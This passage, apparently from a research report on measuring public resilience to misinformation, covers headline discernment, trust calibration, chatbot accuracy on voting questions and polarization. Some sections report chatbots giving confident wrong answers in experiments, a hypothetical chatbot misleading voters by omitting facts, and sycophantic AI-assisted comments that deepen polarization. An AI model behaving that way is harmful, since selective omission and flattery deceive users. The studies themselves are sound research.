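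Results also depend on where researchers recruit their participants. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had a d′ about 0.6 higher than people from the survey marketplace Lucid, a larger gap than the one between Democrats and Republicans (about 0.4). Maertens and colleagues also found that the recruitment company affected how well their test's structure held up more than whether people were American or British. A government that changed its survey supplier could easily mistake the resulting shift in scores for a decline in public judgement.

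Pfänder and Altay analysed a larger set of 303 results from 67 publications, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, although 88% of the participants were in the United States or Europe. They compared average accuracy ratings because most studies do not publish the individual answers needed to calculate d′. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and rated it higher in 298 of the 303 results. Where individual answers were available, about 80% of people gave true headlines a higher average rating than false ones. People's errors were also larger for true news than for false news by 0.32 standard deviations, so they leaned towards doubt.

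Sultan and colleagues found no such lean, and the format of the answers may explain part of the disagreement. In Pfänder and Altay's data the lean towards doubt was about 0.5 on four-point scales, 0.2 when people chose between two answers, and roughly zero on seven-point scales. It was also stronger when headlines came with pictures, as they do on Facebook. The level of doubt in a single survey is therefore hard to interpret by itself, though a change in that level is more informative if the format has stayed the same.

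The average bias can also be zero when the public is divided, with half the people believing nearly everything and the other half almost nothing. For that reason, *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers, 2026), a study of claims about Russia's war against Ukraine, analysed how strong each person's bias was regardless of its direction.

People are also biased towards claims that suit their political side. In both meta-analyses, they were about equally good at telling true from false whether or not a headline suited their side, but they had a much higher threshold for believing headlines that didn't. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this "myside bias" as a separate factor alongside discernment and the general threshold. A population's discernment and general threshold could stay the same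 while each party became steadily less willing to believe accurate news that favours the other.

### Falsehoods written by AI

People wrote most of these headlines. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, has pooled the experiments on AI-generated misinformation. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises this analysis, which covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants.

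People rate AI-written falsehoods as more accurate and credible in recent studies than in older ones, but they have become more sceptical of synthetic images and video. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the IPIE, write in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that people now often find false machine-written text more believable than truthful information. If so, d′ for that material would be negative. Six crude claims from GPT-4 in early 2024 are weak evidence against this.

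The most consistent countermeasure was giving people corrective information before exposure, such as short explanations of how AI systems produce text, reminders that these systems make mistakes, and prompts to think about accuracy. Across studies, this lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Labels marking content as AI-made or misleading slightly lowered credibility on average, but the effect varied so much with wording, timing, and design that the IPIE advises against relying on labels alone.

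These figures describe only belief in falsehoods, so they have the same weakness as the ministry's announcement. The invented warning in the worked example also shifted judgements of false headlines by 0.43 standard deviations on its own scale, with almost no gain in discernment. The corrective information the IPIE recommends resembles the videos that made Tulin and colleagues' participants more doubtful but no more discerning. Ratings of true items from the same experiments would be needed to tell whether the corrective information helps.

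The timing of a correction is also less settled than the IPIE's conclusion suggests. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 1,223 participants a warning designed to lower trust in AI-generated information before they read a misleading AI-written article. The warning lowered that trust, but the article still influenced their reasoning. Debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence. Other kinds of warning may work better. Baird and colleagues judge the evidence strong for explaining manipulation techniques in advance, though they add that the protection fades without reminders. A survey taken a week after such a lesson could therefore find people much less susceptible than one taken a year later.

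### Choosing headlines

The choice of headlines in a test can determine whether people appear to believe too much or too little. Nearly all the studies in Pfänder and Altay's analysis took false headlines from fact-checking sites. Three American projects with 10,170 participants instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and people judged them soon afterwards. Discernment was lower, and people leaned towards believing too much instead of too little. These headlines are probably closer to what people face early in a campaign, before fact-checkers have examined its claims. Most experiments also show equal numbers of true and false headlines, which is far from the mix in an ordinary news diet and may itself put people on guard.

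Headlines also become dated. The one about Hyatt's small bottles was news when the test's makers chose it, but a young adult taking the test in 2026 has little reason to have heard of it. Maertens and colleagues compare this to intelligence tests, which need periodic updating. They report that in August 2022 the questions still fitted together statistically as well as in 2020, and that scores predicted performance on a related test even better. This suggests the questions still measure the same skill, but they could all have become harder without changing how they relate to one another. The national average would then fall even though nobody's judgement had got worse.

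### Scores and behaviour

A good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour online. Older Americans tell true headlines from false ones better than younger Americans do, yet other studies that Sultan and colleagues cite find that they share more misinformation. People who agree to take online surveys may be unusually competent for their age, which would explain some of the contradiction. The task probably explains some too, because it makes people think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling through a feed. But people can also avoid false claims in ways a headline test doesn't measure, such as never visiting unreliable sites.

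It is even less clear that the scores predict resistance to a conversation with an AI system. The IPIE's experiments mostly used fixed passages of text, and Valenzuela and Herasimenka expect the results to understate the persuasive power of chatbots, which can answer objections.

Even with better headlines, a discernment test could miss campaigns that mislead people with true statements. For example, a chatbot whose operator wants voters to oppose a nuclear power station might spend twenty minutes describing projects that ran years late, giving the correct cost of each, and recounting the evacuation of Fukushima. It would never mention the reactors that opened on time or the deaths that coal smoke causes. Someone with perfect discernment would rightly accept every statement and could still come away with a distorted view of nuclear power. Experiments suggest that packing a conversation with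 facts is a large part of what makes chatbots persuasive. If so, a competent campaign is likely to take this form, and a country's average d′ could stay at 1.05 while the campaign misled its people.

Among these instruments, Truth Quest comes closest to testing whether people notice what a chatbot leaves out. Its category of contextual deception presents real information in a misleading frame, which people recognised 56% of the time, not much better than chance. They were judging one short claim at a time, and the frame was visible on the page. To notice a chatbot's omission, a voter would have to know the missing information already or go and look for it.

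## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

A voter who goes looking for what a chatbot left out has to decide which sources to believe. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so people depend on scientists, journalists and other experts for most of what they know. A resilient population needs to trust the reliable ones. Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a source and how reliable it is.

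### Two countries with the same average

Suppose pollsters in two countries ask people to rate, from 0 to 100, their trust in five reliable news sources and five unreliable ones. People in country A give the reliable sources 80 on average and the unreliable ones 20. People in country B give both kinds 50. Average trust is 50 in both countries, but in a crisis people in A would know which sources to trust, while people in B would believe a false report as readily as a true one.

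The simplest measure that separates the two countries is the trust gap:

trust gap = average trust in reliable sources − average trust in unreliable sources

The trust gap, which is trust in reliable sources minus trust in unreliable ones, is 60 points in A and 0 in B. It measures for sources roughly what discernment measures for headlines, while average trust is closer to response bias. Average trust can rise while calibration gets worse. If people in B raised their trust in unreliable sources from 50 to 60, their average trust would rise to 55 and their trust gap would fall to −10.

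If experts have graded the sources on a scale instead of sorting them into two groups, researchers can also calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation measures whether people put sources in the right order, but not how much more they trust the reliable ones. People who gave every reliable source 52 and every unreliable one 48 would have a correlation of 1 and a trust gap of only 4 points.

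Researchers should calculate either figure for each person before averaging. Suppose half of a country gave the reliable sources 80 and the unreliable ones 20, and the other half did the reverse. Every source would average 50, as in country B, although nobody gave any source a middling score. Only the spread of individual trust gaps would reveal the split.

### Who decides what is reliable

Measuring a trust gap requires someone other than the respondents to rate the sources' reliability. The best-known ratings of news sites come from NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists score sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owners. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they mostly agreed. This suggests that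 the raters were not careless, but raters with similar backgrounds could also agree because they share a bias.

Critics of NewsGuard accuse it of that. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission two months later, wrote to Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft about their dealings with NewsGuard and accused them of belonging to a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard also faces objections from the left. Consortium News, an American site critical of US foreign policy, sued it in 2023 over its rating. If people who distrust a source also reject the experts' rating of it, they will reject a trust gap calculated from that rating too.

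A tracker could reduce the problem by publishing the gap under several sets of ratings, so readers can see whether the choice of ratings matters. It could also rate individual statements instead of outlets, much as Science Feedback did with social media posts. Ratings of statements are easier to check, but someone still has to choose which statements to test.

### What the trust surveys contain

The largest regular survey of trust in news is the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's annual *Digital News Report*. For the 2026 edition, the institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based, 37% of them trusted the news, the lowest figure since the series began in 2015, and trust fell in 29 markets. The institute asks whether people can trust "most news most of the time", so a careful reader who trusts only three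 good newspapers could reasonably say no.

The institute also asks people in each country to rate individual news brands from 0 to 10, which is closer to what is needed to measure a trust gap. It cautions that these scores reflect public opinion and don't assess which brands deserve trust. The brands it lists are also mainly large, established outlets, so there are few unreliable sources to compare with the reliable ones.

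The OECD's trust survey covers public institutions as well as the media. According to *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the OECD's report on the latest wave, 40% of people across 33 member countries rated their trust in the national government at 6 or more out of 10 in 2025, and 43% rated it at 4 or less. In the countries with data from every wave, the share rating it at 6 or more was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. The questions have stayed mostly the same, so the survey is good for following trends.

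But we cannot tell from the survey whether a population has lost its judgement or noticed a decline in its institutions. In Greece, for example, trust in the news media fell from 22% in 2023 to 19% in 2025, according to the news site ot.gr (2026). Greeks may be becoming cynical about good journalism or correctly judging bad journalism, and we would need an independent rating of Greek outlets to help decide which.

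The OECD found that people who think their government bases decisions on the best available evidence also tend to trust it more. But both answers come from the same respondents, and someone who is fed up with politics will probably rate the government low on both evidence use and trust. The correlation therefore doesn't show that trust follows the actual quality of the evidence.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the 2026 *Digital News Report*, 44% of active users of AI news trusted it, but only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources. Like other surveys of trust in AI answers, this one can't show whether that trust is warranted without data on how often the answers are right.

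### How often chatbots are right

Voting rules are a good test of a chatbot's reliability because officials publish the right answers. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a test that the American nonprofit commissioned before the November midterms. The testers took common voter questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features.

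In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in a third of its voting answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

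Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit responded that it got comparable results on the web interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The 13.9% also averages over tools rather than voters. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors across all the questions but have far fewer users than ChatGPT or Google, so the typical voter probably got better answers than the average suggests.

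Other tests in 2026 produced higher figures, largely because they counted different things. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found problems in 29% of answers to general voting questions in English. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 6% of answers were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and most of the other flawed answers were merely incomplete. The combined 12% is close to the nonprofit's figure. In May, Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), but its questions went well beyond voting rules.

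Refusals also complicate the count. NewsGuard regularly tests whether ten leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that they did so 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, by NewsGuard's count, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose less steeply, from about 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%. In the midterm test, the tools gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. A reliability score that ignored refusals would miss most of that difference.

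Users also need to know more than an AI system's error rate. Marchal and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system should depend on demonstrated competence, whether others can test and refute its claims, and good intellectual habits. If two chatbots each get one answer in ten wrong, one that flags its doubtful answers is much safer to rely on than one that always sounds certain.

### How far people follow chatbots

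Researchers can measure calibration directly by controlling how often a chatbot is right and observing how often people follow it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did this in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants solved seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

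Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give, at random, the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation either way.

In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, so these averages understate the effect on people who asked.

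The table shows the share of participants who followed the chatbot's advice after consulting it. The last column, the trust gap in behaviour, is how much more often people followed right advice than wrong advice.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
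| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Participants in the last row earned money for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the group without pay or feedback, although they still followed it more than half the time. The experiment combined pay and feedback, so it cannot separate their effects.

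Consulting the chatbot also raised people's confidence. In the first experiment, participants with access were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was about 51%, only 5 points higher than that of people working alone. Confidence therefore rose about twice as much as accuracy. In the third experiment, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

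These experiments probably overstate how badly people judge chatbots in everyday life. Participants had good reason to trust a chatbot with short puzzles, since chatbots normally solve them, and this one failed only because the researchers told it to. The wrong answers were also the ones people were already inclined to give. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the work "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use.

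Feedback matters in conversation too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of hard questions about science, logic and probability with an LLM. It always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded participants 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. People generally trusted the model from the start and lost that trust only when they had evidence of its mistakes.

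Such evidence is scarce outside the laboratory. A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot learns of the error too late to register, and someone who receives a slanted account of a candidate may never find out. Only 4% of AI news users regularly open the original sources, so most have little chance of discovering which answers were wrong.

Asking people how much they trust AI is still useful. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a three-question trust scale had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. But a survey question will miss some reliance. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* argues that a chatbot's framing can shape someone's belief while the person still feels that they reached it independently. A tracker should therefore both ask about trust and test how often people follow wrong advice.

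### The cost of trusting too little

People who ignore a chatbot avoid being misled by it, but they also lose its help. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave separated participants who consulted the chatbot at most once from those who used it more. Without a time limit, those who consulted it at most once solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Those who used it more solved 80.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 20.4% when it was set to give wrong ones.

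Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, the frequent users averaged about 50%, and the people who ignored it did no worse. If it had been right nine times in ten and people had used it the same way, the frequent users would have solved about 74% (0.9 × 80.0 + 0.1 × 20.4). This comparison is rough, since participants chose how much to use the chatbot. It does suggest that whether it is sensible to ignore a source depends mainly on how reliable the source is, so a tracker has to measure both trust and reliability.

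Distrust can also spread from fakes to genuine material. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 Britons versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video deceived few people outright, but it left many unsure whether it was real, and these people trusted news on social media less. Whether that is a loss depends on which news they would otherwise have believed. Their trust gap would have widened if they became warier only of anonymous accounts, but not if they became equally wary of a public broadcaster's posts.

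### The liar's dividend

General doubt helps people with something to hide. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake, as the Malaysian minister did. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI, although thousands of people had been there.

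The best evidence on whether politicians benefit from calling true stories misinformation comes from Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). In five survey experiments, they told more than 15,000 Americans about real political scandals and varied how the politician responded. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing, and this held among supporters of both parties. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

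That exception may not last. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing fake video was cheap and common, and people who have since seen many fakes may be readier to believe a politician who disowns a real recording. A tracker could show people genuine clips, give a random half of the viewers a false denial as well, and compare how many in each group doubt the clips. Repeating the test every year would show whether the dividend is growing. Surveys of trust in news probably would not show this, because in the experiments the false denials protected the politicians without lowering general trust in the media.

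## Measuring polarization of beliefs

National averages can hide a divided country, as in the example where half the people trusted only reliable sources and the other half only unreliable ones. A campaign may aim for that kind of division, and can deepen it without changing the national average. A tracker therefore also has to measure polarization. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of the word. For persuasion campaigns, the main distinction is between belief polarization, the distance between groups' answers on questions of fact or policy, and affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own political side and their warmth toward the other.

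### Spread, gaps and peaks

Suppose a survey asks people to rate a policy from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). The simplest measure of how far they differ is the variance:

variance = average of (each answer − overall average)²

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is in points on the original scale. Calculating it requires no information about groups, which is convenient but also a weakness. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, compare two imaginary societies. In one, people take positions at random on every issue, so the variance is high but there are no camps. In the other, half the people slightly agree with every statement on a list and the other half slightly disagree. The variance may be much lower, even though the two halves disagree on every statement.

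A group gap compares the camps directly:

gap = average answer in group B − average answer in group A

Researchers can also look for two peaks in the answers, which would mean that many people hold each of two opposing views and few are in between. A common test is the bimodality coefficient:

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) ÷ kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient combines skewness, which measures how lopsided the answers are, with kurtosis, which measures how much extreme answers contribute to the variance. A bell curve scores 0.33, a flat distribution scores 0.56, and a population split evenly between 0 and 100 scores 1. Researchers often take a score above 0.56 as a sign of two peaks. Two groups can have very different average answers without producing two peaks. If two equally sized groups have bell-shaped answers with averages 40 points apart, the peaks merge into one once the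 standard deviation within each group reaches 20 points.

### Two camps at 30 and 70

Suppose half the people in a country average 30 on the policy and the other half average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each camp. The table shows how the measures change in three scenarios. The last column is the part of the total variance due to the distance between the camps.

| Situation | Camp averages | Overall average | Gap | Overall standard deviation | Variance between camps |
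|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 and 70 | 50 | 40 | 22.4 | 80% |
| A campaign moves everyone up by 5 | 35 and 75 | 55 | 40 | 22.4 | 80% |
| Two opposing campaigns push each camp outward by 5 | 25 and 75 | 50 | 50 | 26.9 | 86% |
| Each camp closes ranks (standard deviation of 5) | 30 and 70 | 50 | 40 | 20.6 | 94% |

A campaign that moves everyone up by 5 points leaves the gap between the two camps at 40, so a tracker that measured only polarization would miss it. If two opposing campaigns each move one camp 5 points away from the other, the gap widens to 50 but the average stays at 50, so the accounting identity would show no population effect. A tracker therefore needs to measure both the average and the gap. Foreign operators have tried to inflame both sides of a dispute at once, although research on Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 found no measurable effect on polarization.

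When opinions within each camp become more alike, the overall standard deviation falls, although most people would say the country had become more polarized because hardly anyone is left in the middle. Mehlhaff (2024), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, argues that polarization means both difference between groups and similarity within them, and proposes a "cluster-polarization coefficient" to capture both. The table's last column gives the simplest form of this coefficient as a percentage.

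### Deciding who is in which camp

American researchers usually measure polarization between Democrats and Republicans. Young and colleagues point out that this measure can rise even if nobody changes their mind, because people may get better at choosing the party that matches their views. Suppose half of people score 30 on a policy scale and half score 70. If 70% of the people who score 30 support party A and the rest support party B, with the reverse among those who score 70, supporters of A average 42 and supporters of B average 58, a gap of 16 points. If the 70% rises to 90% in both groups, the party averages become 34 and 66, and the gap doubles to 32 although nobody's opinion on the policy has changed.

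Most democracies also have more than two parties, so Young and colleagues find the camps with k-means clustering, which needs no party labels. The algorithm starts with two centre points, assigns each respondent to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average position of its respondents, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The team then measures how far apart the two clusters are, how much people within each cluster differ, and how equal the clusters are in size. They consider a society most polarized when the two clusters are far apart and equally large, and people within each differ little.

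The algorithm always returns two clusters, even when the public's opinions have a single peak, so changes in the scores are more informative than the scores themselves. Asking people whether their country is divided, as the Edelman Trust Barometer does, is easier but worse, because people consistently overestimate how far apart political groups are.

### Facts and feelings

Hameleers and van der Meer (2025), in *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism for Misinformation Research*, use the term "epistemic polarization" for the process by which political camps come to hold conflicting factual beliefs. On a single question, the size of the disagreement is:

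factual gap = share of one group giving an answer − share of the other group giving it

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2010 poll in which 45% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said that Barack Obama was born abroad, a gap of 37 points. If 45% of each party had said so, the gap would have been zero, but the country would have been worse informed. A tracker should therefore report accuracy alongside the factual gap.

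Affective polarization is usually measured with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning neither warm nor cold:

affective polarization = rating of own party − rating of the other party

Someone who rates their own party 70 and the other party 30 has a score of 40, the difference between the two ratings. The score can fall either because people like the other party more or because they like their own party less, so both ratings are worth publishing.

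### Long-running data

The longest series comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), academic surveys that began in 1948. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) reports that the average difference between the two party ratings rose from 24 points in 1980 to 51 in 2020. Nearly all of the increase came from colder ratings of the other party. The share of party supporters who rated the other party zero rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020.

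Part of that rise comes from a change in survey method. The ANES relied on live interviewers until 2012, when it added online questionnaires, and it dropped in-person interviews in 2020 because of the pandemic. People who answered online were 8 to 9 points more polarized than people interviewed in person in the same year. When Tyler and Iyengar estimated the trend for in-person interviews alone, the rise since 1980 was 18.9 points instead of 27.1. They could not tell which method measures polarization more accurately, because people may soften their views for an interviewer or exaggerate them online.

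One experiment tested whether a long political questionnaire makes people sound more partisan. It randomly assigned 1,000 Americans to answer 10 to 12 minutes of questions about either politics or shopping. The politics group then rated the parties about the same as the shopping group did.

Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that when in-person interviews resumed in 2024, the average rating of the opposing party was 26, down from 31 in 2016 and 48 in 1978. The article warns against interpreting these ratings as hatred. Since the 1980s the survey has asked about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party" instead of "Democrats" and "Republicans", so people may think of party leaders when they answer. The parties have also moved apart on policy, so cooler feelings may be a reasonable response. *Measuring affective polarization*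 (2026), a review of nearly 15 years of research, finds that scholars are still unsure how best to measure affective polarization.

Researchers had also disagreed about whether ordinary Americans were moving apart on the issues themselves. Young and colleagues applied their clustering method to ANES data and found that issue polarization rose between 1988 and 2024, mainly because the two clusters moved further apart between 2008 and 2020.

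The Cooperative Election Study has surveyed tens of thousands of Americans online in most years since 2006, compared with a few thousand in a typical ANES. Its size lets researchers compare states and small groups, and unlike the ANES, it did not switch from interviewers to the internet. Democrats and Republicans have moved further apart on several of its policy questions, including abortion.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, covers many countries by asking experts on each one to rate how far its society has split into hostile political camps. Its recent reports have found more countries where polarization is rising than where it is falling. Some country rankings of resilience use V-Dem's scores. The scores cover places with few opinion surveys, but they are based on experts' impressions, so they will be too high if experts overestimate division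 as the public does.

*Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) uses a statistical model to estimate ideological and affective polarization in 92 countries over 49 years. The model produces smooth trends, which help in comparing decades but could blur a sudden jump during a campaign. Young and colleagues analysed surveys from 105 countries between 1999 and 2022 and found that cultural issues divided people most. In less developed countries, most people belonged to the culturally conservative cluster, while in more developed ones the two clusters were closer in size.

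Feelings about parties are harder to compare across countries. Surveys use different scales, so *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* converts party ratings to a common scale of 0 to 10. In a country with eight parties, researchers must also decide how to combine people's feelings about the seven they don't support.

### Answers people don't believe

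A Republican who knows that unemployment has fallen under a Democratic president may still tell a pollster that it has risen, to show which side he is on. Political scientists call this expressive responding. It makes the two parties' answers to factual questions differ more than their beliefs do.

Bullock and colleagues set out a simple model of it. A respondent chooses between two answers, one of which flatters their party, and picks the one with the higher value:

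value of an answer = (1 + payment) × chance that it is right + pleasure of cheering (if it flatters their party)

Suppose a Democrat values answering correctly at 1 and thinks there is a 30% chance that the pro-Democratic answer is right. Without payment, the honest answer is worth 0.7 to her and the partisan one 0.3 plus the pleasure of cheering for her party, so she gives the partisan answer if that pleasure is worth at least 0.4. With an additional payment of 1 for a correct answer, the pleasure has to be worth at least 0.8. Payment should therefore draw honest answers from people who enjoy cheering only moderately. But if she thinks both answers are equally likely to be right, she loses nothing by cheering, whatever the payment. For this reason, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know.

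In the first experiment in "Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics" (Bullock et al., 2015), the average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers fell from 11.8% of the answer scale to 5.3% when a correct answer earned an entry in a prize draw. In the second, it fell from 14.5% to 5.8% when participants were paid for correct answers, and to 2.8% when they were also paid for answering "don't know". Bullock et al. concluded that differences in factual belief between the parties may be more illusory than real.

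*Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a review of 12 articles, disputes that conclusion. Many of the questions covered topics that few people argue about, such as government spending on debt interest, so the partisan gaps were small to begin with. In the second experiment, the researchers also paid for "don't know" answers and counted them as neutral. Someone who would have sincerely guessed in their party's favour could therefore take the payment and appear less partisan.

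Payment has had less effect on questions that people do argue about. In one study that the review describes, people answered questions such as whether humans cause global warming and whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. The gaps between the parties were mostly 30 to 50 points, and payment cut them by about a third. Payment made no difference on questions about COVID-19, where the gaps were up to 50 points. A separate analysis of phone location data found less social distancing in Republican-voting counties, which also suggests that the disagreement was sincere.

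In some experiments that pay respondents for correct answers, respondents could have looked the answers up. Matthew Graham of Temple University avoided this in 2025 by asking more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet released. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and by 0.38 with a $2 bonus for a correct forecast, and this reduction in the gap was not statistically significant (Dolan 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). In another experiment around the same election, however, paying for accuracy shrank the party gap in inflation forecasts by about 70%.

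Across the American experiments, payments and similar techniques reduce party gaps by about a quarter on average, so a measured gap of 20 points would typically contain about 15 points of real disagreement. This is a rough guide because the reduction ranges from nothing to more than half, depending on the question. A better approach would be to pay a random part of each survey's sample for accurate answers every year. The tracker could then show whether a campaign had changed what people believe or only made them more inclined to give answers that favor their party.

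The uncorrected party gap in survey answers is still useful. *Expressive Survey Responding* argues that the loyalty behind a partisan survey answer also drives behaviour outside the survey. In one experiment, the gap was about 5 points when each person's payment depended on their own answer, and about 13 points when it depended on a group's majority vote. A real election is more like the group vote, since no single voter's accuracy determines the result. The uncorrected gap may therefore predict votes better than the corrected gap, though it may describe beliefs less accurately.

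### How AI affects polarization

Conversations with AI can reduce political polarization. In the experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Affective polarization fell when the chatbot's response was not what people would expect from a supporter of that party.

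The score fell in two ways. When a chatbot from the opposing party agreed with participants, they mainly felt warmer toward that party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, they mainly felt colder toward their own party. If someone rates their own party 70 on the thermometer and the opposing party 30, raising the second rating to 40 lowers the score by 10 points, but so does lowering the first to 60. A campaign that demoralized one party's supporters could therefore register as an improvement. The researchers also assigned the chatbots their party and opinions, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary chatbot use.

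Outside the laboratory, AI may be polarizing what people say in public. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the three months after, and used the same months a year earlier to control for seasonal changes. They estimated each comment's political leaning by comparing its wording with phrases that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants".

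After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. This was equivalent to moving the median user on each side into the most extreme 30% of that side. The change was concentrated among people who rarely commented, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI help. Comments also became less toxic and hostile, even those that appeared to be written by people, so someone tracking only hostility would have concluded that polarization was falling.

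Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to sycophancy. Comments that seemed AI-assisted tended to echo the post they were answering. This softened arguments between opponents but reinforced agreement among allies, and the second effect was larger.

This explanation is less secure than the shift itself because it depends on identifying AI-assisted comments. The team counted a comment as AI-assisted if it was among the 30% that an early OpenAI detector rated least likely to be human. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, even though nine of the sample's twelve months predate ChatGPT, so it must have misclassified a great many human comments. The 2022 midterm elections also fell within the study period, though the team's checks suggest that they did not cause the shift. Comments also show what people were willing to post, which may differ from what they believe.

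Repeated conversations are closer to how people use chatbots, but the data on them can't always be used to measure polarization. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) contains conversations that 770 Italians had with chatbots once a week for four weeks, on topics such as climate change. After each conversation, participants rated how much their opinion had changed, but not in which direction, so the ratings can't show whether opposing camps moved closer together or further apart.

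### When agreement is a warning sign

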